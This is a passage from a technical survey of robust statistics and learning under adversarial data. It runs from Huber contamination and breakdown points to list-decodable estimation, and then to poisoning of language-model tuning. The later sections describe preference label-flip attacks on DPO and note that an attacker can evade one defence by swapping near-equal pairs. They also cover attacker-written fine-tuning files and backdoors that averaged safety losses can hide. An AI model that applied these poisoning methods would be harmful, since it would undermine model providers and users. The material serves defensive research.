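If the learner only has to work for one fixed distribution, the gap between the rates of malicious and nasty noise that a fast algorithm can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, a standard assumption in cryptography), Blanc and colleagues construct, for any number r, a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy despite malicious noise at some rate η. Under nasty noise at rate η/r, no fast algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy on the same class.

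The construction hides a secret key in the labels of certain inputs, and a fast learner can't predict the remaining labels without it. The malicious adversary can add a false label next to a true one, but the contradiction shows the learner which parts of the key are unreliable. The nasty adversary can replace the true labels, which leaves no contradiction. Because the encoded keys consist mostly of 0s, this adversary can change every 1 to a 0 within its corruption limit, after which all keys look alike.

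Blanc and colleagues designed this class of rules for this purpose, and they leave open whether natural examples exist. They also show the gap is much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning that adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at rate η, some fast learner withstands nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because the malicious adversary imitates each replacement by planting two examples, one to cancel the honest example and one to take its place.

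## Huber contamination and the breakdown point

Two decades before Valiant added an adversary to learning theory, the statistician Peter Huber studied bad data in the simpler task of estimating one quantity from many measurements. Some of the measurements are wrong, and nobody knows which. Because the task has no labels, we can calculate exactly how much damage a given share of bad measurements can do.

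### Huber's model

In Huber's model of 1964, each measurement comes independently from the mixture

(1 − η)P + ηQ,

where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution at all. With probability 1 − η the measurement comes from P, and with probability η it comes from Q. Points from P are "inliers" and the rest are "outliers" or "gross corruptions", in the terms of *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017). The statistician has only the mixed sample and wants to know something about P, such as its mean.

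The adversary may know P and the estimator but must choose Q before the sample is drawn. Q therefore can't depend on which honest points are drawn, and the adversary can't remove any of them. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes this adversary as oblivious to the inliers and able only to add outliers. Kearns and Li's malicious adversary has slightly more freedom because it can react to the examples the learner has already received.

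In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues define a much stronger "full adversary". This is the nasty adversary without the labels, and it edits the sample after seeing all of it. They prove that the full adversary can imitate any oblivious one, so a guarantee against edited samples also covers Huber's mixtures, though the reverse may not hold.

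### The mean and the median

Changing one of n measurements moves their mean by 1/n of the change. The change can be any size, so a single bad point can move the mean anywhere, however large the sample is. In Huber's model, any η above zero is enough to move the mean anywhere. If P has mean 0 and Q puts all its weight at L/η, the mean of the mixture is L, which can be any number.

The median is much harder to move because it depends only on the order of the points. Let P be the standard normal distribution, with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The worst Q, as the statistician Po-Ling Loh notes, puts all its weight on one side, say far to the right. Everything below m then comes from P and makes up a share (1 − η)Φ(m) of the data, where Φ(m) is the probability that a standard normal measurement is below m. The median is the point where this share reaches one half:

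(1 − η)Φ(m) = 1/2.

The median does not depend on how far to the right the bad points are. An adversary who edits the sample does more damage by moving points from the left to the right. The share below m is then Φ(m) − η, so the median solves Φ(m) = 1/2 + η.

| Bad share η | Shift of the median when the adversary adds points | Shift when the adversary replaces chosen points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
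| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 2.33 |

For small η the shifts are about 1.25η and 2.5η, so editing doubles the shift, just as it doubles the best achievable error in learning theory. Both shifts grow without limit as η approaches 1/2.

In Huber's model, no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median. To see why, take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, one centred at −m and one at m. The most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event, their total variation distance, is 2Φ(m) − 1. An adversary can hide the difference by adding to each distribution what the other has in excess, which is possible if

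(1 − η)(2Φ(m) − 1) ≤ η.

At equality, this rearranges to (1 − η)Φ(m) = 1/2, the equation for the median. The two mixtures are then identical, so any estimate is at least m away from one of the two centres. Kearns and Li's proof with two rules works the same way. The adversary can hide a total variation distance of η/(1 − η), which is also the lowest error a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee under malicious noise.

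When the data are clean and normally distributed, the median needs about 57 percent more measurements than the mean to be equally precise. Huber proposed a compromise that penalises small deviations by their square, as the mean does, and large ones in proportion to their size, as the median does. The cut-off between small and large depends on η.

### The influence function and the breakdown point

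Another statistician, Frank Hampel, developed two ways to measure how sensitive an estimator is to bad data. The influence function gives the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a point x, per unit of contamination:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) of [T((1 − t)P + tδₓ) − T(P)] / t

Here T(P) is the value of the estimator on the distribution P, and δₓ is the distribution with all its weight on x. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator. For the mean, the curve is x minus the true mean, which is unbounded. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is about 1.25 for any x above the centre and −1.25 for any x below, which gives the shift of 1.25η.

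A derivative at zero contamination may be a poor guide to what happens at 30 percent. Hampel writes in a published comment on Davies and Gather's *Breakdown and Groups* (2005) that he wanted an indication of how far one could trust the linear approximation based on that derivative. The simplest he could think of was the distance to the point where the estimate becomes infinite. This is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data with which an attacker can push the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.

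Hampel's rule of thumb is that the linear approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. This seems a little generous for the median's worst-case shift. At η = 0.125, the approximation gives 0.16 and the true shift is 0.18. At η = 0.25 the figures are 0.31 and 0.43, and at η = 0.4 they are 0.50 and 0.97.

In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version of the breakdown point for a fixed sample of n points. It is k/n, where k is the smallest number of points an adversary must replace to be able to drive the estimate to infinity. The breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n for the median. With 99 measurements, an adversary would have to replace 50 to break the median.

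### Why the ceiling is one half

No translation-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding c to every measurement also adds c to the estimate. It's natural to require this of a temperature estimator, since converting from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to every reading and should add the same amount to the estimate.

Hannu Oja, in another comment on Davies and Gather's paper, gives an identity that leads to a short proof. Given six measurements, an adversary can make sample A by adding c to the first three, or sample B by subtracting c from the last three. Adding c to every point of B gives A, so the estimates for A and B must differ by exactly c, and at least one of them must be at least c/2 from the estimate for the original data. Each sample has only three altered points, and the adversary can make c as large as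 they like, so the estimator breaks down at one half. If the adversary makes the altered half an exact copy of the unaltered half, shifted far away, there is no way to tell from the data which half was altered.

Without equivariance, the ceiling disappears. An estimator that always returns 7 has a breakdown point of 1, but only because its output doesn't depend on the data. Davies and Gather also describe a less obvious case, a regression estimator that cuts off any estimate above n or below −n, where n is the sample size. The estimate can't go to infinity, so the breakdown point is formally 1. On clean data, the cut-off stops affecting the estimate as n grows, and the estimate converges to the right answer. Davies and Gather write that they know of no situation in which a ceiling below 1 can be proved for reasonable estimators without equivariance.

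Xuming He replies in a comment that such constructions violate the spirit of the breakdown point, which he thinks of as the smallest share of contamination that could make an estimate uninformative. Marc Genton and André Lucas propose a formal definition along these lines. Under their definition, the clipped estimator breaks down after one bad point, because an extreme enough point sends it to n or −n whatever the other data are.

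This reading seems better when the attacker supplies a large share of the data. If a quantity is known to lie between 0 and 100, an estimate confined to that range can't be wrong by more than 100, even at η = 1. But at η = 1 the attacker may still be able to choose any value in the range, and the only way to prevent this entirely is to ignore the data, as a model with fixed weights does.

### Many dimensions

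A breakdown point of 1/2 doesn't guarantee a small error when each data point consists of many numbers. Suppose each point has d independent coordinates, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator takes the median of each coordinate separately. Its breakdown point is 1/2 for any d. But an adversary who controls a fraction η of the points and places them far out along the diagonal shifts every median by about 1.25η, so the whole estimate is off by about 1.25η√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the error is about 1.25, a hundred times the error in one dimension.

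Other classical estimators have similar problems. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the data. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) shows that its error can also grow in proportion to √d. The Tukey median, another generalisation of the median, has an error that doesn't grow with d, but the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in d. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) considers various coordinate-independent methods that delete apparent outliers and average the rest. Their breakdown points are at most 1/(d + 1), which is about 0.01 percent for d = 10,000.

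Deleting the points farthest from the centre doesn't solve the problem, because clean points are far from the centre too. Their typical distance is √d, or 100 in this example. If the bad 1 percent all lie 100 away in the same direction, none of them is unusually far out, but together they move the mean by 1.

In 2016 Diakonikolas and colleagues and, independently, Lai and colleagues found fast algorithms that largely avoid this growth. Both rely on the fact that bad points can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. To move the mean by Δ, the bad points must on average be Δ/η away from the honest mean. This adds at least

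(1 − η)Δ²/η

to the variance in that direction. With η = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the addition is 99, when the variance should be 1.

The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues deletes points until no direction has a suspiciously large variance, then returns the mean of the points that remain. A 2009 algorithm by Klivans and colleagues for learning linear separators deletes points in much the same way, but its error depends on the dimension.

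The error of the filter depends on how much extra variance it has to overlook. The most extreme honest points, a share of η, contribute about η log(1/η) to the variance. A full adversary can remove them and add bad points that contribute the same amount, so the total looks normal. Setting Δ²/η equal to η log(1/η) gives

Δ = η√log(1/η),

which is the filter's error up to a constant factor. It doesn't depend on d. Leaving out the constant, it is about 0.02 for η = 0.01, compared with 1.25 for the separate medians. If the variances and correlations are also unknown, Diakonikolas and colleagues can still estimate the whole distribution to within a total variation distance on the order of η log^(3/2)(1/η), but they need roughly d²/η² samples.

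Lai and colleagues point out that an adversary can use a few bad points as decoys, so that the direction with the largest variance is unrelated to the shift in the mean. After removing obvious outliers, their algorithm therefore divides the space into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. The ordinary mean is safe in the low-variance half, because a large shift there would have increased the variance. The algorithm repeats this on the high-variance half until one dimension is left, where it takes the median. The error is on the order of η√log d for normal data with equal variance in all directions. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

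All these guarantees require η to be below some constant and make assumptions about the clean data. If clean data could have arbitrarily heavy tails, an algorithm would have no basis for calling a distant point suspicious. The filter is for normal data and a few other specific families. Lai and colleagues need only a limit on the fourth moments, which restricts how often extreme values occur, but the error then rises to about η^(3/4)√log d. They show that no method can do better than order η^(3/4) under this weaker assumption.

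The difference between adding bad points and editing the sample also matters for fast algorithms. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) gives a fast algorithm whose error for Huber's mixtures is on the order of η, without the factor √log(1/η). Lower bounds in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) suggest that no fast algorithm can avoid this factor against an adversary who edits the sample. The factor is modest, about 2.1 at η = 0.01.

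### Wrong preference labels in language-model training

Nobody has a comparable theorem for all the weights of a large language model, but researchers apply Huber's model to the preference data used in tuning. Each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer, and some of the labels are wrong. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports that more than 25 percent of the feedback in a widely used Anthropic data set is inconsistent.

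Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for training on such pairs. It computes a score g, which is high if tuning has made the model favour the answer labelled better. The loss is −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) acts as the model's probability that the label is right. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(g). This factor is 0.1 for a label with a 90 percent probability of being right and 0.99 for a swapped label with a 1 percent probability. Wrong labels can therefore affect the weights most, although the factor never exceeds 1.

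If the swaps are random and η is known, there is a simple correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as

[(1 − η) × loss with the given label − η × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2η).

On average this equals the loss on the correct labels. The factor 1 − 2η comes from Angluin and Laird's model of random label noise, and the formula divides by zero at η = 1/2.

Fujisawa and colleagues treat the data as a Huber mixture in which Q produces swapped pairs and η can be anything below 1/2. They calculate influence functions for DPO and four variants, including the corrected loss above. In all five, the influence of a swapped pair does not fall to zero as the pair becomes more implausible. It does fall to zero under their own loss, Hölder-DPO, which multiplies each pull by σ(g)^γ for some positive γ. With γ = 1, the swapped pair's pull drops from 0.99 to about 0.01,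 while the honest pair's pull drops only from 0.1 to 0.09.

The influence function is a derivative at η = 0, so the result ignores effects that grow with η² and doesn't prove that Hölder-DPO tolerates 49 percent wrong labels. To estimate η from the data, the method also assumes that a model trained on clean data would give the swapped labels almost no chance of being right. That assumption may hold for annotators who make obvious mistakes, but an attacker could swap labels on pairs where the two answers are almost equally good.

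*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an adversary who chooses which labels to flip, up to K out of N. It considers log-linear models, which score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features. In these models, flipping a label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by a fixed amount, which the defender can calculate before training. The proposed method deletes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, without trying to identify the labels the attacker flipped. The defender must know an upper limit on the number of flips, and the guarantee fails if K is too low.

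A test of the deletion defence used 160,000 pairs, 30 percent of them with swapped labels, and measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker swapped the most damaging pairs, deletion reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. That is close to a best case for the defence, because it deletes the same pairs that this attacker chooses. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, adding deletion to a standard penalty on large weight changes reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118.

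The bound itself does not mention a ceiling of one half, but one appears in the worst case. If every pair could do the maximum damage, the bound on the error in the gradient is

4βη + 2βη/(1 − η),

where η = K/N and β is a setting of DPO. Under the same assumptions, no two gradients can differ by more than 4β anyway. The bound reaches 4β at exactly η = 1/2, and beyond that it guarantees nothing.

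## Learning when most of the data are bad

An adversary who controls half of the measurements can conceal which half is clean by supplying a shifted copy of the clean data. An adversary with a larger share can supply more copies. If the clean share, α = 1 − η, is 0.25, the adversary can supply three copies of the clean cluster, each shifted to a different place. The true mean could then be the centre of any of the four clusters, and a larger sample would not show which one, because it would add points to all four.

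A learner with a list of four possible answers still has far fewer to consider than a learner with no data. Much of the research on mostly bad data is about how short such a list can be and how little extra information a learner needs to choose from it.

### Several answers instead of one

Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum and Santosh Vempala introduced list-decodable learning in 2008. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that receives a badly garbled message may return a short list of possible originals. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant call a problem list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within a distance r of the truth. When the problem is to estimate a mean, m must be at least about 1/α, because the adversary can build that many identical clusters.

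A short list of answers is possible because bad points that resemble the good ones can't move the estimate far, and the learner can put very different points in a separate cluster with its own answer.

Charikar and colleagues make this precise with a simple procedure that assumes unlimited computing time. Suppose αn of the n points are honest. Call a set of at least αn points stable if every subset with at least α²n/2 points has a mean within r of the set's own mean. The learner collects stable sets, adding one only if it shares at most α²n/2 points with each set already collected. When no more sets qualify, the learner outputs the mean of each collected set.

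The list is short because the sets barely overlap. With α = 0.25, each set contains at least a quarter of the points, and any two share at most 1/32 of the points. Six such sets would cover at least 6/4 − 15/32 ≈ 1.03 times the whole data set, which is impossible, so the list has at most five answers. In general, it has at most 2/α.

One of the learner's answers is close to the truth if the honest points form a stable set. The learner has collected either that set or another set that shares at least α²n/2 points with it. In the second case, the mean of the shared points is within r of both sets' means, so the two means are at most 2r apart.

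The size of r depends on the variance. The shared points make up at least a fraction α/2 of the honest points. If their mean is Δ away from the honest mean, they add at least (α/2)Δ² to the honest variance in that direction. If that variance is at most σ², then Δ is at most σ√(2/α), and the error of the best answer is at most about 2.8σ/√α. This bound is 5.7σ for α = 0.25 and 28σ for α = 0.01.

These errors don't depend on the number of dimensions d. If a learner instead listed a few hundred randomly chosen data points, the list would probably include an honest one at α = 0.01, but for d = 10,000 even an honest point is typically 100σ from the mean.

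Searching through all subsets takes exponential time, so Charikar and colleagues also give a fast algorithm. It assigns each data point its own estimate of the mean, with a penalty that keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipsoid. A bad point can affect an honest point's estimate only by stretching the ellipsoid. The algorithm then checks how well each point fits an average of at least αn/2 of the estimates. Honest points fit fairly well because there are about αn of them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fit badly and starts again. Finally, it clusters the estimates and repeats the procedure within each cluster. It returns a list of order 1/α answers with an error of order σ√(log(2/α)/α). If α is at least 0.51, the list needs only one answer.

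### What happens as the clean share shrinks

In *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) proved that the best possible error is of order σ/√α if the learner knows only an upper bound on the variance.

An example shows why the error can't be much smaller. Suppose each coordinate of each data point is independently σ/√α with probability α and 0 otherwise. For any coordinate, the points with the value σ/√α there make up a share α of the data, and their variance is at most σ² in every direction, so they could be the honest points. Each of the d coordinates therefore gives a possible honest group, and the means of these groups are about 1.4(1 − α)σ/√α apart. If a list has fewer than d answers, at least one of these means is half that distance or more from every answer on the list. Half the distance is about 1.1σ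 for α = 0.25 and about 7σ for α = 0.01.

Stronger assumptions about the clean data allow a smaller error. If the clean data are normally distributed with the same known standard deviation σ in every direction, the best error for a list whose length is of order 1/α is of order σ√log(1/α). The table leaves out constant factors.

| Clean share α | Length of the list | Error if only the variance is limited | Error for normal data |
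|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 2σ | 1.2σ |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10σ | 2.1σ |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100σ | 3.0σ |

The list length and both errors grow without limit as α approaches 0, and the guarantee can become worthless well before that. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.0001, the error in the third column is 100σ, so a list of randomly chosen data points would be about as accurate.

Reaching the smaller error for normal data is also slow. The 2016 filter deletes points far from the median, but the median is unreliable without an honest majority. In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the filter with a "multifilter", which can split the data into several overlapping subsets, at least one of them cleaner than the original. But variance is a poor guide here, because honest points at a distance Δ from the overall mean add only about αΔ² to it. For α = 0.01 and Δ = 10σ, that is no more than the σ² that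 normal data have anyway.

The multifilter therefore uses polynomials of higher degree k, which are more sensitive to a distant minority. The error is then about σα^(−1/(2k)), leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on k. For α = 0.01, this is 10σ for k = 1, 3.2σ for k = 2 and 2.2σ for k = 3. But the sample size and running time grow roughly as d^k or faster.

### Choosing from the list with trusted examples

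A list is of limited use to someone who has to act on one answer. Charikar and colleagues therefore define the semi-verified model, in which the learner also receives k trusted examples, known to come from the clean distribution. They have in mind projects such as crowdsourcing, where one can afford to check a few answers but not all of them.

About log m trusted examples are enough to choose from m candidate answers. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for normal data with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Suppose one candidate is within r of the true mean. The learner takes each pair of candidates that are at least 4r apart, projects the trusted examples onto the line between them, and rejects the candidate farther from the average of the projections. The good candidate is very probably never rejected.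 If so, any other candidate that remains is within 4r of it, and so within 5r of the true mean.

For example, suppose a list of 100 candidates includes one within 2 standard deviations of the mean. Five trusted examples give a final error of at most 10 standard deviations with probability above 99 percent. For a list of 10,000 candidates, seven are enough. With d = 10,000, the average of five trusted examples alone would be off by about 45 standard deviations.

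The conversion also works in the other direction. If a method needs only k trusted examples, a learner who has none can draw k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as trusted. All k are honest with probability about α^k, so the learner can expect at least one fully honest draw in about (1/α)^k attempts. Running the method on every draw gives a list of about that many answers. With k = 3, this is 64 answers for α = 0.25 and a million for α = 0.01. So k trusted examples can be enough only if a list of about this length is possible.

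Charikar and colleagues use this to prove that some problems require many trusted examples. Suppose the clean data are normally distributed, but the learner is given only the fact that their variance is at most σ² in every direction. For α = 0.01, even a list of 2^(d−1) answers has at least a 50% chance of missing the mean by 0.49σ or more. A learner that does better at least half the time therefore needs at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) trusted examples, however much untrusted data it has. With d = 10,000, this is about 1,500. Without untrusted data, the learner would need about 42,000 examples for the same accuracy, so untrusted data might still greatly reduce the number of examples that need checking.

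### Longer lists with smaller errors

A learner can use trusted examples to pick the best answer on a list, but this doesn't make that answer any more accurate. Until 2025, nobody knew whether a longer list could bring the error close to zero if the list's length didn't depend on d. Chen and colleagues proved that it can when the clean data are normal with a known standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

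Earlier methods look for a subset that overlaps with the honest points, as the procedure with stable sets does. The overlap may be very unrepresentative of the honest data. For instance, the top 1 percent of a standard normal sample averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

Chen and colleagues instead count how many means are compatible with the data. A mean is compatible if a normal cloud around it, scaled down to a share α, fits inside the data everywhere. If the compatible means are far apart, at least half of each cloud is closer to its own centre than to any other. Each cloud then has at least α/2 of the data to itself, so there can be at most 2/α of them. When the centres are closer together, the clouds overlap and the argument needs a finer estimate of how much of each cloud is closest to its own centre. The result is that a list of length

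L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/r²))

is enough for an error of r, whatever the dimension. Chen and colleagues also prove that L can't be much shorter.

A "slightly larger" list would not be enough in their motivating case, α = 0.25 and r = 0.01, although they raise the possibility. The proof of their own lower bound implies that the list needs at least 200 answers for r = 0.1, and more than 10^260 for r = 0.01.

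A list this long may still be useful in theory, because choosing from it takes only about (log L)/r² trusted examples. Averaging trusted examples alone takes about d/r², so the untrusted data help only if d is larger than log L. Ignoring constants, for α = 0.25 this requires more than about 190 dimensions when r = 0.1 and 19,000 when r = 0.01.

The running time is much worse. It is the sum of two terms. The first is d raised to a power of order log²(1/α)/r², which gives an exponent of about 190 for α = 0.25 and r = 0.1, again leaving out the constant. The second is doubly exponential in roughly the same quantity. The algorithm is polynomial in d for fixed α and r, but nobody could run it at this accuracy.

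### Crowds in which most workers are wrong

Trusted examples can also help in classification when most of the labels come from hostile workers. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, note that without extra information the lowest error a learner can achieve is about 1 − α. With trusted labels, their algorithm can reach any target error, even if, say, 80 percent of the workers are adversarial. The number of trusted labels needed depends on α but not on the size of the data set.

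In the simplest case, honest workers never make mistakes and every worker labels every item. If more than 80 percent of the workers agree on a label, at least one of them is honest, so the label is right. If no more than 80 percent agree, the learner asks for a trusted label and dismisses everyone who got the item wrong, which is at least a fifth of the workers. After at most five such dismissals, honest workers are in the majority. This method depends on the same workers labelling many items, so that one wrong label discredits a worker's others, and it cannot be done with a file of anonymous examples.

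*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) covers a case in which each source supplies very little data. Its example is a market survey in which each customer rates a few randomly chosen products, and a company wants to know what students think. The survey doesn't record who is a student, and the other customers may answer in any way. Suppose each rating is positive or negative, all students agree, and each customer rates ten products. If students make up more than 1/1024 of the customers, the company can work out nearly all their opinions by asking students about a fixed number of products, however many products there are.

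The threshold comes from the number of possible answers. Ten ratings can form 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. If students make up exactly 1/1024 of the customers, the others can submit each of the remaining 1,023 patterns equally often. Every pattern is then equally common whatever the students think, so the survey contains no information about their opinions. Above the threshold, the students' pattern always makes up more than 1/1024 of the responses, so the company can rule out at least one pattern for every set of ten products. If each student's rating is wrong 10 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 1/357.

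The positive result requires a survey of roughly n^10 customers for n products. The negative result holds for a survey of any size and shows that untrusted data can be useless even when some of them are honest.

### No clean data

At α = 0, the adversary can submit the same file whatever the clean distribution is. The file then contains no information about that distribution, so no learner can guarantee a better result than one that ignores the file and uses only the trusted examples. Estimating the mean from k trusted examples gives an error of about σ√(d/k). With no trusted examples and no prior knowledge, no possible mean can be ruled out.

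A fine-tuning file written entirely by an attacker has α = 0. Any reliable information about the intended behaviour must come from somewhere else, such as the starting weights or safety examples that the provider adds.

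## What can be guaranteed when the attacker supplies every example

Recent guarantees for tuning large models limit the attacker's part in the data, as the classical bounds do. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that the attacker alters at most T of the n examples that adapt a model. In *Tuning without Peeking* (2025), users' preferences steer a model's training over several rounds, and the attacker controls up to m preferences per round. The probability that the attacker changes the final model is at most

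(2m + 1)b / √(2πs),

where s is the number of users and b is a parameter of the method. With b = 1 and 10,000 users, the bound is about 8 percent for ten bad preferences per round. It passes 100 percent at 125 bad preferences, a share of only 1.25 percent. At full control the bound is about 8,000 percent, which is true of any probability.

A file with no clean data contains no information about the clean distribution, so a sharper theorem wouldn't help. The proof for classification takes only a few lines, but some of its premises fit fine-tuning badly.

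### Why the file carries no information

Suppose that one of two rules, c₁ or c₂, sorts emails correctly, but the learner doesn't know which, and that the rules disagree about an email u. An attacker with full control can send the same file S in either case, so the learner's hypothesis has the same distribution in both. If every clean email is a copy of u, a hypothesis that is right under c₁ is wrong under c₂. The learner's error probabilities under the two rules therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. A learner who ignores the file and flips a coin for each email has an error of exactly 1/2 under both rules.

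The same reasoning works for any set of possible targets. Let A(S) be the hypothesis that a learner A outputs after training on S, and err_c(h) the error of a hypothesis h when the target is c. Then

max over c of err_c(A(S)) ≥ min over h of max over c of err_c(h),

where h may include coin flips. The right-hand side is the best worst-case error that anyone can guarantee without data. Kearns and Li's adversary has to match the planted examples to the honest ones, and for that it must know the true rule. With no honest examples to match, an attacker can be completely ignorant of the target.

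The argument assumes that a clean target exists independently of the file, that the learner has no other information about the target, and that the attacker can submit anything.

### Whose target, and what the provider already knows

There may be no clean target separate from the fine-tuning file. If an insurer wants a model that sorts claims in its own way, the insurer's examples may be the best definition of the task that anyone has. A hostile customer's examples also accurately show what that customer wants, and they are bad only by the provider's standard.

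*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two standards by using one distribution of prompts and answers for the customer's task and another for safe behaviour, and measuring the tuned model's loss on each. The argument above then applies mainly to the task. A provider can't guarantee good performance on a task if the file that describes it is rubbish, but this hardly matters, since the bad model goes to the customer who wrote the file.

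The provider knows much more about safe behaviour before the file arrives, because it has the released model and may have the data from the original safety training. But it doesn't know when a customer legitimately needs something the released model refuses to do.

At η = 1, information from outside the attacker's file can make a guarantee possible, but it doesn't make the file useful. For example, if the quantity being estimated is known to lie within a certain range, always answering with the middle of that range limits the error, and no way of using the file does better in the worst case. This is awkward for a fine-tuning service, because customers pay for the effect their files have on the model.

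### Attackers who must tell the truth

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, study an attacker who can add any number of examples but must label them correctly. The learner also has m honest examples, and some rule in its class fits all the data. Any such rule the learner picks has an error of at most about d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The added examples don't weaken this bound because the chosen rule must still fit the honest examples, and with high probability every rule in the class that fits them has a small error.

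With 10,000 honest emails and a million planted ones, η is 99 percent, but the bound is the same as it would be without the attacker. In this case the bound depends on the number of honest examples, not their share of the data.

The attacker can still choose where the remaining errors fall. Suppose the inputs are points between 0 and 1, the true label of every point is negative, and the learner labels as positive the longest interval that contains no negative example. To get a particular point classified as positive, the attacker adds correct negative examples everywhere except in the gap around that point, until this gap is the longest. This attack works on almost any point, although the learner's overall error stays small. A learner that outputs the shortest interval covering all the positive examples is nearly immune, because correct examples can only extend its interval toward the true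 one.

Some classes of rules have no such safe choice. Blum and colleagues prove that, for linear separators in two or more dimensions, no learner can generally keep the share of attackable inputs small. A learner can keep that share small if the clean data leave a gap around the boundary, but the number of honest examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

Banning false labels also isn't enough when the attacker supplies every example. The attacker could send a million copies of one phishing message, all correctly labelled as spam. If c₁ and c₂ agree about that message, the learner still has no way to choose between them.

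For language models, it's harder to define a truthful example. A provider can impose a roughly similar restriction by rejecting files that contain harmful answers. But Chen, Shen and colleagues cite findings that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when none of the samples are malicious.

### Customers who send the same file

A training algorithm can respond only to what it receives. Suppose a criminal and a firm that tests its clients' computer security upload the same file of programming examples with the same settings. Training on this file has probability p of producing a model that can write working attack code. The firm gets what it needs with probability p, and the provider thwarts the criminal with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 for any training algorithm, including a randomized one.

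To treat the two customers differently, the provider needs information that isn't in the file, such as who the customer is or how they use the finished model. It could instead refuse the file, but that would turn away the firm too. The harm done by refusing a file depends on how many honest customers would send one like it. No honest customer would send instructions for making nerve gas, for example, so the provider can refuse those with little harm.

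The provider can also accept every file and limit how far training moves the model. Chen, Shen and colleagues prove a simple theorem about this. Suppose training keeps the weights within a distance r of the released model's weights, and suppose the loss on safe behaviour changes by at most L per unit of distance in that region. Then

loss of the tuned model ≤ loss of the released model + L·r.

The customer's data don't appear in this bound, so it holds at η = 1. It is still informative because it depends on the starting weights and the limit r, which the attacker doesn't control. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the safe answer, averaged over many prompts. If L·r is 0.69, the typical probability of a safe answer could still halve. The average could also hide a backdoor that affects very few prompts, and the theorem assumes that a suitable L exists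 but doesn't give its value.

With r = 0, the customer gets the released model back, which is robust to any file but useless to anyone who wanted a different model. A larger r lets both honest and hostile customers reach more models, and the only guarantee is that the result will be no worse than the worst model within reach.

Experiments suggest that limiting how far a model's weights can move makes fine-tuning less useful to honest customers. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on one data set and then fine-tuned it on others. Keeping the weights close to their earlier values preserved the first training well, but the model learned less of the new task than when the researchers mixed in examples from the earlier stage. The experiment did not test whether the model refused dangerous requests, because the first data set consisted of instructions for general tasks such as summarising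 and reasoning.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) measured harmful answers directly and compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant meant to preserve safety. On two Llama models and four data sets, SafeLoRA made the models safer but consistently less accurate. Results for Qwen models were more mixed, and in one case SafeLoRA made both safety and accuracy markedly worse.

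### How few examples a teacher needs

Even if some fine-tuning file would produce a dangerous model, the attacker still has to find it. Machine teaching is the general study of this problem. A teacher knows which rule the learner should learn and looks for the smallest set of examples that will produce it.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, give a definition for classes of yes-or-no rules. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in the class fits. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever rule needs the longest one:

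TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

The definition requires the sequence to work on every learner who outputs a rule that fits the examples. This prevents a teacher and a learner from agreeing on a private code in advance. Otherwise, they could number the rules and agree that showing the 500th possible input means "rule 500", whatever label that input has.

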